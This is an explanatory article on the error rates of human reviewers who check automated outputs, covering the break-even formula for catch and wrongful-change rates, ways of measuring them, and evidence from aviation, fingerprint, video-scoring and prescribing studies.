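# Error rates of human reviewers in automated workflows, and how task design shapes them

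## What a human review step does and the errors it can make

Many automated processes include a review step, where a person can accept, change or reject the machine's output before it takes effect. For example, a program reads a prescription, a scan or an invoice and produces an answer, which a person then checks. Hospitals, insurers, benefit offices, police forces and software companies all run review steps, sometimes because the law requires one, but mostly because the machine makes mistakes and the organisation hopes a person will catch them.

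Human reviewers catch some of an automated system's errors, approve others, and occasionally change a correct answer to a wrong one. Researchers can count how often each happens, and the counts can shift with how an organisation sets up the task.

Drug alerts are among the most common review steps in medicine. A doctor enters a prescription, software checks it, and a warning appears if the drug looks unsafe for that patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, simulated this process in an experiment with medical students. When an alert appeared, the student could remove the medicine, or give a reason for overriding the alert and prescribe it anyway. The absence of an alert is also an output. It means the software has passed the prescription, but the doctor may still notice that it is dangerous.

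In diagnosis, for example, software may mark a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray, and a doctor then accepts, rejects or revises the finding. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says this changes the clinician's job from making a decision to reviewing one. It adds that the arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

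When an insurer processes a claim, software may read the amount from a repair invoice, and a claims handler then checks it against the scanned invoice before the insurer pays. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of 1,250.00 becoming 12,500.00. The mistake is tiny when measured in characters, but if the handler misses it, the insurer pays ten times too much.

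In all of these settings, the machine's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer changes or rejects it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine output is wrong** | Error caught | Error accepted (a miss) |
| **Machine output is correct** | Correct output spoiled | Correct output accepted |

The handler who corrects 12,500.00 to 1,250.00 has caught an error. If she approves 12,500.00, the error reaches the final decision. If the software had the total right and she replaces it with the subtotal from the line above, she has spoiled a correct output. Lonkar's list of review outcomes is similar but adds an entry for ambiguous cases that the reviewer escalates to someone else. An escalated case has one of the four outcomes once somebody decides it.

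Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. This is easy to forget because organisations add reviewers to remove errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes oversight at its best as reducing both the risks that come from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces.

### Counting errors before and after review

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's software processes 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. The claims handler catches 60% of the wrong ones (30 claims), but she also changes 4% of the right ones (38 claims).

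The handler catches 30 of the 50 errors and misses 20. She also wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct claims, which adds 38 errors. The insurer ends up with 58 wrong claims, compared with 50 without her review.

Three rates produce this result. Call the machine error rate q (the share of outputs reaching the reviewer that are wrong), the catch rate s (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects), and the wrongful change rate f (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects). The share of cases that are wrong after review is then

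q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f

The term q(1 − s) covers the machine errors that escape, and (1 − q)f covers the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if this sum is smaller than q, the error rate without any review:

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f < q

Taking q(1 − s) from both sides leaves (1 − q)f < qs, and so

f < qs / (1 − q)

The claims handler reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes less than 0.05 × 0.60 / 0.95, or about 3.2%, of the claims the machine got right. At that rate, she catches 30 errors in every 1,000 claims and introduces another 30, so the insurer pays for a review that doesn't reduce the total. If she wrongly changed 4%, she would have to catch 76% of the machine's errors, rather than 60%, to break even.

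The limit is tight because correct outputs usually outnumber wrong ones by a lot, and it gets tighter as the machine gets better. Here is the same handler, still catching 60% and spoiling 4%, behind three different machines:

| Machine errors per 1,000 | Errors that escape | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 112 | 15% |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 3.2% |
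| 10 | 4 | about 40 | about 44 | 0.6% |

The reviewer is well worth having when the machine is poor, but when it is good she more than quadruples the number of errors. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because a real reviewer's catch rate and wrongful change rate would probably change as the machine improved. Still, an organisation that upgrades its software and keeps its old review step should recalculate how the step affects total errors.

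A reviewer can detect an error and fail to correct it, although the formula assumes she properly corrects every error she detects. A handler can see that 12,500.00 is wrong and type 125.00. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food-assistance programme, assigns separate probabilities to flagging an error and correcting it. With the AI's detection fixed at 80%, the simulation varied the chance that a reviewer successfully corrects a real flagged error. Review of AI-flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target when that chance was 60%, and 21 when it was 100%. Failed corrections still used review time. If the claims handler detects 30 errors but fixes only 80% of them, she removes 24, 64 errors remain after review, and her break-even falls to about 2.5%.

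The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which is often false. Suppose an escaped error costs the insurer ten times as much as a spoiled claim. The 50 original errors then cost 500 units, while the 20 escapes and 38 spoiled claims cost 238, so the handler cuts the total by more than half. Doctors seem to make this kind of trade on purpose. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) cite dermatologists who over-diagnose malignant moles because missing one is so much worse. This lowers their measured accuracy but probably makes their patients safer. A designer therefore needs to know how many errors of each kind occur and how bad each kind is.

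### Why reviewers go along with a wrong machine

Research on people who work with automated aids divides their errors into two types. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice from the machine. In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues used faulty software that made both errors possible. When the software did not flag a dangerous medicine, a student who prescribed it made an omission error. When the software flagged a safe medicine, a student who then left it out made a commission error.

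Both count as misses in the table of four outcomes, since the machine was wrong and the person let it stand. A doctor who overrides a correct alert makes the opposite mistake, a wrongful change, by rejecting good output. Published labels do not always distinguish the two. Lyell and colleagues also score an overridden correct alert as an omission error, because the dangerous drug still reaches the patient. Anyone comparing figures across studies has to check what each study counted.

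Writers often attribute these errors to automation bias or complacency, and often blur the two. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist accepts the software's mark as the answer and stops looking. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire for it, finds that definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and performance fails as a result. Challen and colleagues write that people working in a clinic are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, they are handling several tasks, and their shift is nearly over.

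In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. On this account, automation bias would cause commission errors and complacency would cause omission errors. This is a useful first guess when investigating a failure, but the evidence is less clear-cut. The complacency questionnaire paper lists commission errors among the results of complacency too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, tries to explain both phenomena with a single model of attention, though researchers had mostly studied them separately until then.

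Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even though they had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Researchers call this looking but not seeing, and simple laziness doesn't explain it well. Managers who rely on a log of which documents a reviewer opened can therefore miss this kind of error.

### Bainbridge, and the cockpit experiments

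In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants and similar processes, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the controller is working. If the computer takes in more variables than a person can and applies its rules faster, the person cannot really follow it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

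Bainbridge also expected operators to monitor a system poorly once it had run well for a long time. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

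Only some of this applies to a claims handler. She reviews separate cases one at a time and can usually stop and think, while the plant operator watches a process that keeps moving. But she also has to spot a wrong answer somewhere in a long run of correct ones, and signing off each case is a lot like filling in the log.

Aviation researchers measured the problem in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors, and the definition of automation bias now in general use comes from this research. The cleanest comparison is in a laboratory study that Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

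Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons in response to certain events. There were 100 events in all. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could check the aid using the same screen.

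On the six events where the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.) The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the students without an aid, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it was right.

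Her figures are complete enough to apply the formula. The aid was wrong on 12 events out of 100, and the students caught 5.64 of those (47%). Of the 88 events where the aid was right, they failed on 4.97, or 5.6%, just under the break-even rate of 6.4%. The total therefore fell only from 12 errors to 11.33. Students with the aid did clearly better than students without it, but barely better than the aid alone. Some of the 4.97 failures were surely slow or forgotten button presses rather than considered rejections of good advice, and the participants were students earning course credit. The study is a clear demonstration that a reviewer can catch nearly half of a machine's errors and still leave the total almost unchanged.

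In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested an instruction to verify every directive, the word "Verify" on the screen, and a second crew member. None reduced omission errors (missing events when the aid was silent) or commission errors (following its wrong instructions). Students who had both kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not affect omission errors.

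### More output to review

Since then, the main changes have been in the amount and kind of output. If software drafts 10,000 decisions a day instead of 1,000, it makes ten times as many errors at the same error rate, and the organisation has to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each case, or leave some cases unchecked.

Much of the newest software relies heavily on people to check its output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks), cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. The output is also harder to check than a gauge reading. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a language model gives a fluent, coherent recommendation, clinicians are less likely to work out an alternative and so more likely to miss an error. This is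 more a plausible mechanism than a measured effect.

Some direct evidence of reviewer errors comes from studies of people checking agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants read a step-by-step record of an agent's actions on a computer and missed small errors that had large consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

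## Measuring a reviewer's error profile

The people who supervised a coding agent felt confident and still missed defects, so an organisation can't learn a reviewer's catch rate by asking her. It has to compare her decisions with the right answers. This takes some work, and organisations may be tempted to use the override rate instead because software can log it automatically.

### Why the override rate is not enough

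The override rate is the share of all machine outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. In the earlier example, the claims handler changed 30 wrong claims and 38 correct ones out of 1,000, so her override rate was 6.8%. Two other handlers could have the same rate and do very different work:

| | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct claims spoiled (of 950) | Override rate | Errors after review |
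|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent handler | 50 | 18 | 6.8% | 18 |
| Handler in the example | 30 | 38 | 6.8% | 58 |
| Handler who changes claims at random | 3 | 65 | 6.8% | 112 |

The override rate is qs + (1 − q)f. It combines overrides of wrong outputs with overrides of correct ones, and separating the two requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

If the organisation knows the machine's error rate, the override rate puts an upper limit on a reviewer's catch rate, because she can't catch more errors than she makes changes. If the software gets 5% of claims wrong and a handler overrides 2%, her catch rate is at most 40%. Ghanem (2026) recommends this comparison in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, and points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. A high override rate doesn't show that a reviewer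 catches errors, because she may be overriding correct decisions.

### Deciding what to count

Suppose each claim has 20 fields, and the software gets one field wrong in 50 of the 1,000 claims. The machine error rate is 5% per claim but only 0.25% per field. The handler's wrongful change rate also drops, from 4% per claim to about 0.2% per field, although her work is the same. Either unit is legitimate, but combining a rate per claim with a rate per field in the same formula gives a meaningless result. The claim is probably the better unit for the insurer, because the insurer pays claims.

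The organisation also has to decide how to count answers of "not sure". People tend to be unsure about hard cases, so dropping those answers can make a reviewer look much more accurate than she is. It is safest to choose the rule before seeing any results.

Errors also need to be sorted by type and severity. Lonkar proposes five severity classes for financial documents, from cosmetic errors to legally critical ones. The class depends on how the organisation uses the field. For example, a wrong date does little harm in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Lonkar also shows that a weighted average can hide a high rate of critical errors when the other results are good, so the critical error rate should be reported separately.

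### Establishing the right answers

The reference standard is the best available determination of the right answer. Researchers can sometimes build it into the test. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes forensic tests in which researchers assemble pairs of samples of known origin, and examiners decide whether the two samples in each pair share a source.

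In ordinary work, somebody usually has to establish the correct answer afterwards. An insurer might ask the garage what it charged, or have experts read the invoice again. Experts are expensive and they disagree with each other. Lonkar treats an expert's label as a measurement with its own errors and describes a way to deal with them called adjudication, in which two people label the same field independently and someone then resolves any disagreement, keeping both original labels on file. The two may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the labelling rules are unclear, or because the document contradicts itself. If nobody can determine the answer from the document, the correct label is "ambiguous".

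Small errors in the reference standard can noticeably lower a reviewer's measured catch rate. If the insurer's experts mislabel 1% of the 1,000 claims at random, they will wrongly mark about 9.5 of the 950 correct claims as errors. The handler left nearly all of those claims alone, so she now appears to have missed them. Her measured catch rate falls from 60% to about 51%, though her work hasn't changed.

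A reference standard can also be biased towards the AI. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people with teaching experience could spot bad output from an AI system that scores educational videos. One researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary, so the AI could influence the standard used to judge it. To check for this, the researchers recalculated the results using only the ratings experts gave before seeing the AI's output. The apparent benefit of AI help shrank from 0.14 points on a five-point scale to between 0.05 and 0.10.

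But leaving the AI out of the reference standard can also cause errors. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI flagged the error, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A reference standard based on the experts' consensus would have counted the AI's correct judgment as a mistake.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the organisation places in a reviewer's queue to see if she catches it. The organisation doesn't have to work out the right answer separately, and it can choose which kinds of error to test and how many. But someone has to write convincing errors, and reviewers spend paid time on them. The software also has to remove any seeded error that a reviewer misses. Otherwise an insurer, for example, would end up paying a fake claim.

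The main danger is that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. Dong and colleagues had 12 experts score 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching quality, first alone and then with the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points to make them wrong. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not about the planted errors. They excluded eight planted errors from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video.

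This screening is fair to the experts, but it probably raises their score. Nobody caught the DNA mistake, which required outside knowledge. Experts also spotted larger planted errors more often, catching 29% of those two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The AI's own scores were within one point of the reference 92% of the time, so most of its real errors were smaller than any the researchers planted.

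Ghanem suggests measuring this gap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by her miss rate on seeded ones. If she misses 60% of the real errors and 40% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the seeded test understates her miss rate on real errors. The calculation requires some real errors with known answers, so seeding can't entirely replace checking real cases. Ghanem also recommends changing the test set regularly, since anyone who learns what is in it can prepare for it.

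Airports use the same method to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, the X-ray system inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives her feedback. The inserted pictures also make threats appear more often, which helps because people are more likely to miss rare targets. Unlike a reviewer checking a machine's verdict, a screener searches the image herself, but the method carries over easily to a review step.

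Many countries require threat image projection. Under EU rules, a screener at many airports has to retrain and pass a test before she can screen bags again if her hit rate (the share of projected threats she spots) is too low. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, then asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the images.

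The screeners judged that 24% of the images had a badly placed or aligned threat, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They also thought 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. Loose items in a tray caused most of them. When the system projected a threat onto loose items, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when it projected the threat into a bag.

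Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. But these particular flaws can have had only a limited effect, because even if screeners had spotted every unrealistic image, they would still have spotted about 82% of the realistic ones. The hit rate is also useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher hit rates do better on a separate certification test. However, it doesn't account for false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%.

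### Checking a sample of real cases

Instead of seeding, an organisation can establish the right answer for a sample of the cases the reviewer has already handled. The errors this finds occurred in real work, and she doesn't have to know which cases will be sampled. But the organisation has to draw the sample from all her cases, including the ones she accepted.

Many organisations will find it easier to check only flagged cases, but this misses the errors that reviewers let through. If the insurer investigates only the 68 claims that the handler changed, it learns that 30 changes were right and 38 were wrong, but nothing about the 20 errors she let through. Complaints won't reveal all of those errors, because a customer who was paid ten times too much is unlikely to report it.

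The insurer can fix this by also checking a random 300 of the 932 claims she accepted. It should expect to find about six errors, which scales up to roughly 19 escaped errors across all 932 claims. Her estimated catch rate is then 30 / (30 + 19), or about 61%, close to the true figure of 60%. But because the estimate relies on only six errors, ordinary chance variation could have put it anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%.

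The organisation can check the sample in two ways. In blind re-review, a second person reviews the sampled cases without seeing the first decision. In double review with adjudication, two people review every sampled case independently and a third settles their disagreements. Double review takes more staff time, and it still misses any error that both people accept, because the third person never looks at those cases.

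Blind re-review is cheaper, but a disagreement doesn't show which reviewer was right. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners some of the same fingerprint comparisons again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". If experienced people change about one in ten of their own decisions, an auditor should not count every disagreement between two reviewers as an error by the first.

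### Testing the same people without the machine

A catch rate of 60% may be due to the machine's answer misleading the reviewer, or to the cases being hard. An unaided baseline, the accuracy of the same people on the same cases without the machine, helps distinguish the two. If the claims handler reads the invoices correctly without a suggested total, the insurer should change how it presents the suggestion. If she misreads the same invoices either way, she needs better scans or more training. In Skitka's flight simulator, students without the aid hardly ever missed the events that aided students missed, so the events were not too hard.

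Measuring the baseline takes reviewer time, because people have to do the job from scratch. The order of the conditions also matters. Dong and colleagues compared each expert's ratings of videos before and after seeing the AI's scores, and the average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But no group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge. A better design would give each reviewer half of the cases with the AI and half without, then swap the halves for the other reviewers, so that nobody sees a case twice.

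### Separating skill from readiness to object

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because she is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because she objects more often and so also rejects more correct outputs. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell right from wrong outputs separately from the tendency to object.

The theory assumes that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Let H be the share of wrong outputs she objects to, and F the share of correct outputs she objects to. If every objection leads to a proper correction, H is the catch rate and F is the wrongful change rate. Then

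d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 10% becomes −1.28. The first measure, d', is the distance between a reviewer's average suspicion of wrong outputs and her average suspicion of right ones. It is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of her threshold for objecting. It is 0 if she misses wrong outputs as often as she objects to right ones, positive if she is reluctant to object, and negative if she objects readily.

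The experts in the video study rated how far they agreed with each AI score, from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a detection. On that count the experts detected 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28,

d' = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −(−0.15 − 1.28) / 2 ≈ 0.72

So the experts had a modest ability to tell good output from bad, and they were reluctant to object. Part of that reluctance comes from the cutoff the researchers chose. Counting a neutral 3 as a detection would have raised both rates and lowered c. Dong and colleagues also report a measure that uses the whole scale. When a planted error and a correct output are picked at random, the planted error gets the lower agreement rating 77% of the time. Under the same assumptions, this corresponds to a d' of about 1.04, so the two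 calculations roughly agree.

The same skill can produce very different results as the threshold moves. The last column below applies the break-even formula from the previous section, and assumes that reviewers properly correct everything they object to:

| Reviewer with d' = 1.13 | Catch rate | Wrongful change rate | Review reduces total errors if the machine error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
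| No reluctance (c = 0) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| The video experts (c = 0.72) | 44% | 10% | 19% |
| Very reluctant (c = 1.5) | 17% | 2% | 10% |

When the machine is wrong 15% of the time, only the last reviewer reduces the number of errors, although the first has the highest catch rate.

The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an escaped error does k times as much harm as a spoiled output, the threshold with the lowest expected harm is c = ln[(1 − q) / (qk)] / d'. If the machine error rate q is 5% and an escaped error does ten times as much harm, the best c is about 0.57. This gives a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful change rate of 13%, fairly close to the experts' results. If both errors do equal harm, the best c is 2.6. A reviewer with this much skill should then hardly ever object, so the organisation would do better to improve her skill or not use her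 at all.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who report only accuracy and agreement with the AI can't see whether an interface changed how much evidence people demand. Anyone who compares published values of c should check the sign convention. With the formulas above, a positive c means that people tend to accept the AI's advice, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it means that they tend to reject it.

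The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. A reviewer who catches 30 errors out of 30 then has an H of 30.5/31, or 98.4%.

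### Noticing an error without acting on it

Dong and colleagues also found that experts often doubted an AI score without changing their own rating. The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct, so revision rates barely differed between bad and good output, although agreement ratings clearly did.

This was less harmful than it sounds because each expert had already given a rating before seeing the AI's, and that rating stood unless the expert changed it. An expert who distrusted a planted score was right to do nothing. In most review steps, however, the machine's output takes effect unless the reviewer acts, so a claims handler who doubts a payment of 12,500.00 but does nothing has approved it.

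The 44% is therefore the share of errors the experts noticed, not the share they would have corrected in a working review step. A test should record both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists separate conditions for noticing and intervening. To notice a problem, reviewers need the right information and the ability to interpret it. To intervene, they also need the authority and willingness to act, and a remedy that is practical at that moment. If reviewers notice errors but leave them in place, more training in spotting them won't help much.

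### How many cases a test needs

Estimating a rate p to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, requires about p(1 − p)(1.96/w)² independent cases. For a catch rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, a test needs 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.10)², or about 92 seeded errors. A margin of 5 points requires about 369.

The main argument for seeding is that finding the same 92 errors in real work takes far longer. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the insurer has to establish the right answer for about 1,840 claims, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, for about 9,200.

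Measuring the wrongful change rate takes even more cases, because the rate is so close to the break-even limit. The claims handler's rate was 4% and her limit was 3.2%. To tell them apart, the insurer needs a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which takes roughly 2,300 correct claims, though these are easy to find.

A reviewer who catches all 30 seeded errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. For zero observed errors in n cases, Lonkar gives the exact upper limit at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 cases. Showing that an error rate is below one in a thousand would take about 2,995 cases without an error.

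These figures all assume independent cases. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, because whatever makes one of them hard to read probably affects the rest. The video study's 312 ratings of planted errors would give a margin of about 6 points if they were independent. But they came from 12 people rating the same 26 errors, and 26 independent cases would give a margin of about 19 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

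Results for individual reviewers are even less certain. If ten reviewers share 92 seeded errors, each sees about nine, and her catch rate is uncertain by more than 30 percentage points either way. An organisation that wants to compare reviewers has to collect results for months or run a much larger test.

### The fingerprint examiner studies

Fingerprint examination has some of the best data on individual reviewers. When police find a print at a crime scene, they can search it against a database, and the system returns the most similar prints on file. An examiner then reviews these candidates and decides whether any came from the same finger.

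"Black box" studies measure the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them, according to the US National Institute of Justice. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. To make the others difficult, they picked close lookalikes from searches of an FBI database that covered more than 58 million people. Examiners worked through the pairs in a fixed order over several weeks and couldn't go back to earlier ones.

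The examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%, but they wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches. Of the examiners, 85% made this second mistake at least once, although 65% had said they weren't aware of ever having done so since their training. Examiners had rated 13 of the 450 wrong exclusions "very easy" or "obvious".

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2022 with a newer and larger database. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. Each examiner's set had 80 pairs from different fingers and 20 from the same finger. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners did not know this proportion. Examiners declared false matches on 0.2% of the different-finger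 pairs and wrongly ruled out 4.2% of the same-finger pairs.

The earlier wrong-exclusion rate of 7.5% and the later rate of 4.2% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The 4.2% is a share of all responses, including the 15.8% in which examiners judged the print too poor to use. Without those responses, it is about 5%. The two studies also used different prints, so even the smaller drop from 7.5% to about 5% may not reflect better examiners.

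The 2022 results also show that a reviewer's threshold can be very different from the video experts'. If any response other than a declared match counts as a refusal, the examiners refused 99.8% of wrong candidates and 37.4% of right ones, which gives a d' of about 3.2 and a c of about −1.3. They distinguished right candidates from wrong ones far better than the video experts did. They were also very ready to refuse, which makes sense in a profession that regards a false match as the worse mistake.

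Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. In the 2022 study, one examiner made more than half of all the false matches. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* found a similar pattern among 173 people who compare bullets and cartridge cases. 80% made no errors with bullets, 79% made none with cartridge cases, and a small group made most of the errors. An organisation with results like these can do more by retraining or reassigning a few people than by redesigning the whole step, but it will only know this if it breaks the results down by reviewer.

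Neither fingerprint study shows exactly how examiners perform in real casework. The examiners in the 2011 study knew they were taking a test, and most had volunteered. They may have been more careful than usual, or less careful because the results were anonymous and nobody would go to prison. Examiners may also set their decision threshold differently in casework, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes how little anyone knows about the thresholds they use there. The researchers would have preferred to hide test pairs in real casework, but thought this might be impossible where examiners handle physical evidence. A company whose reviewers do everything on a screen can hide test cases more easily than a crime laboratory.

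Another weakness of the 2022 study is that roughly 9% of the about 15,600 expected responses (100 pairs for each of 156 examiners) are missing. A measured error rate will be too low if people skip the cases they would have got wrong. The study limited this bias by not letting examiners skip a hard pair and carry on.

### Estimating error rates from disagreement

Sometimes there is no reference standard and no money to build one, but several people have reviewed the same cases. Their disagreements contain some information about how often they are wrong. Suppose two equally good reviewers give the same yes-or-no answer on 82% of cases. If each is right with probability a, whatever the correct answer is, and they make their errors independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 0.82 when a is 0.9, so each reviewer is probably right 90% of the time. (It also equals 0.82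 when a is 0.1, and the analyst has to assume that the reviewers are better than chance.)

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate each reviewer's error rates when the right answers are unknown. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each reviewer makes each kind of error. Then it works out the right answers again, with more weight on the reviewers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For yes-or-no decisions it generally needs at least three reviewers, because two don't provide enough information to estimate all the error rates.

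The method assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption often fails because some cases are hard for everyone. In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners wrongly ruled out a true match 7.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both rule out the same true match about 0.56% of the time, but the researchers estimated 0.85%.

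Shared errors make reviewers look better than they are, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the two reviewers above both get the same 5% of cases wrong, and are independent and 90% accurate on the rest. They agree on 82.9% of cases, and the calculation gives each an accuracy of about 91%, when the true figure is 85.5%. The problem gets worse if reviewers all see the same wrong suggestion from the machine before answering. Analysts should therefore use judgements that people made without seeing the machine's output, and mix in some cases with known answers to check the estimates.

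## How often reviewers accept wrong advice and reject right advice

In experiments where the researchers knew the right answers, reviewers usually caught between a fifth and a half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrode 5% to 32% of its correct outputs. In some studies of ordinary practice, doctors did better, catching 53% to 85% of errors. Nearly all of these figures come from medicine, so for other fields they are a first guess that needs testing.

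### Prescribing with correct, wrong and missing alerts

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is especially useful because it included an unaided baseline. Each of the 120 medical students worked through nine patient scenarios, three with correct alerts, three with wrong alerts and three with no alerts. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines to prescribe, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

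Correct alerts flagged only the dangerous medicine, while wrong alerts missed it and flagged a safe one. In the scenarios without alerts, the students knew that no software was checking their work. The researchers had also told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the system's built-in drug reference.

| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
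|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students found only 50.9% of the dangerous medicines. Correct alerts made up for most of this shortfall. But when the software was running and failed to flag dangerous medicines, the students found only 22.2% of them. False alerts had an even larger effect, because the students hardly ever withheld a safe medicine without one.

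Most students opened the drug reference. In one scenario of each kind, the system interrupted students with a dose calculation only while they had drug information on the screen, so an interruption shows that a student had opened the reference. When the alerts were wrong, 116 of the 120 students were interrupted. Of these, 92 still missed the dangerous medicine and 69 still withheld the safe one. Some may have looked up the wrong medicines, and others may have looked at the right information without taking it in.

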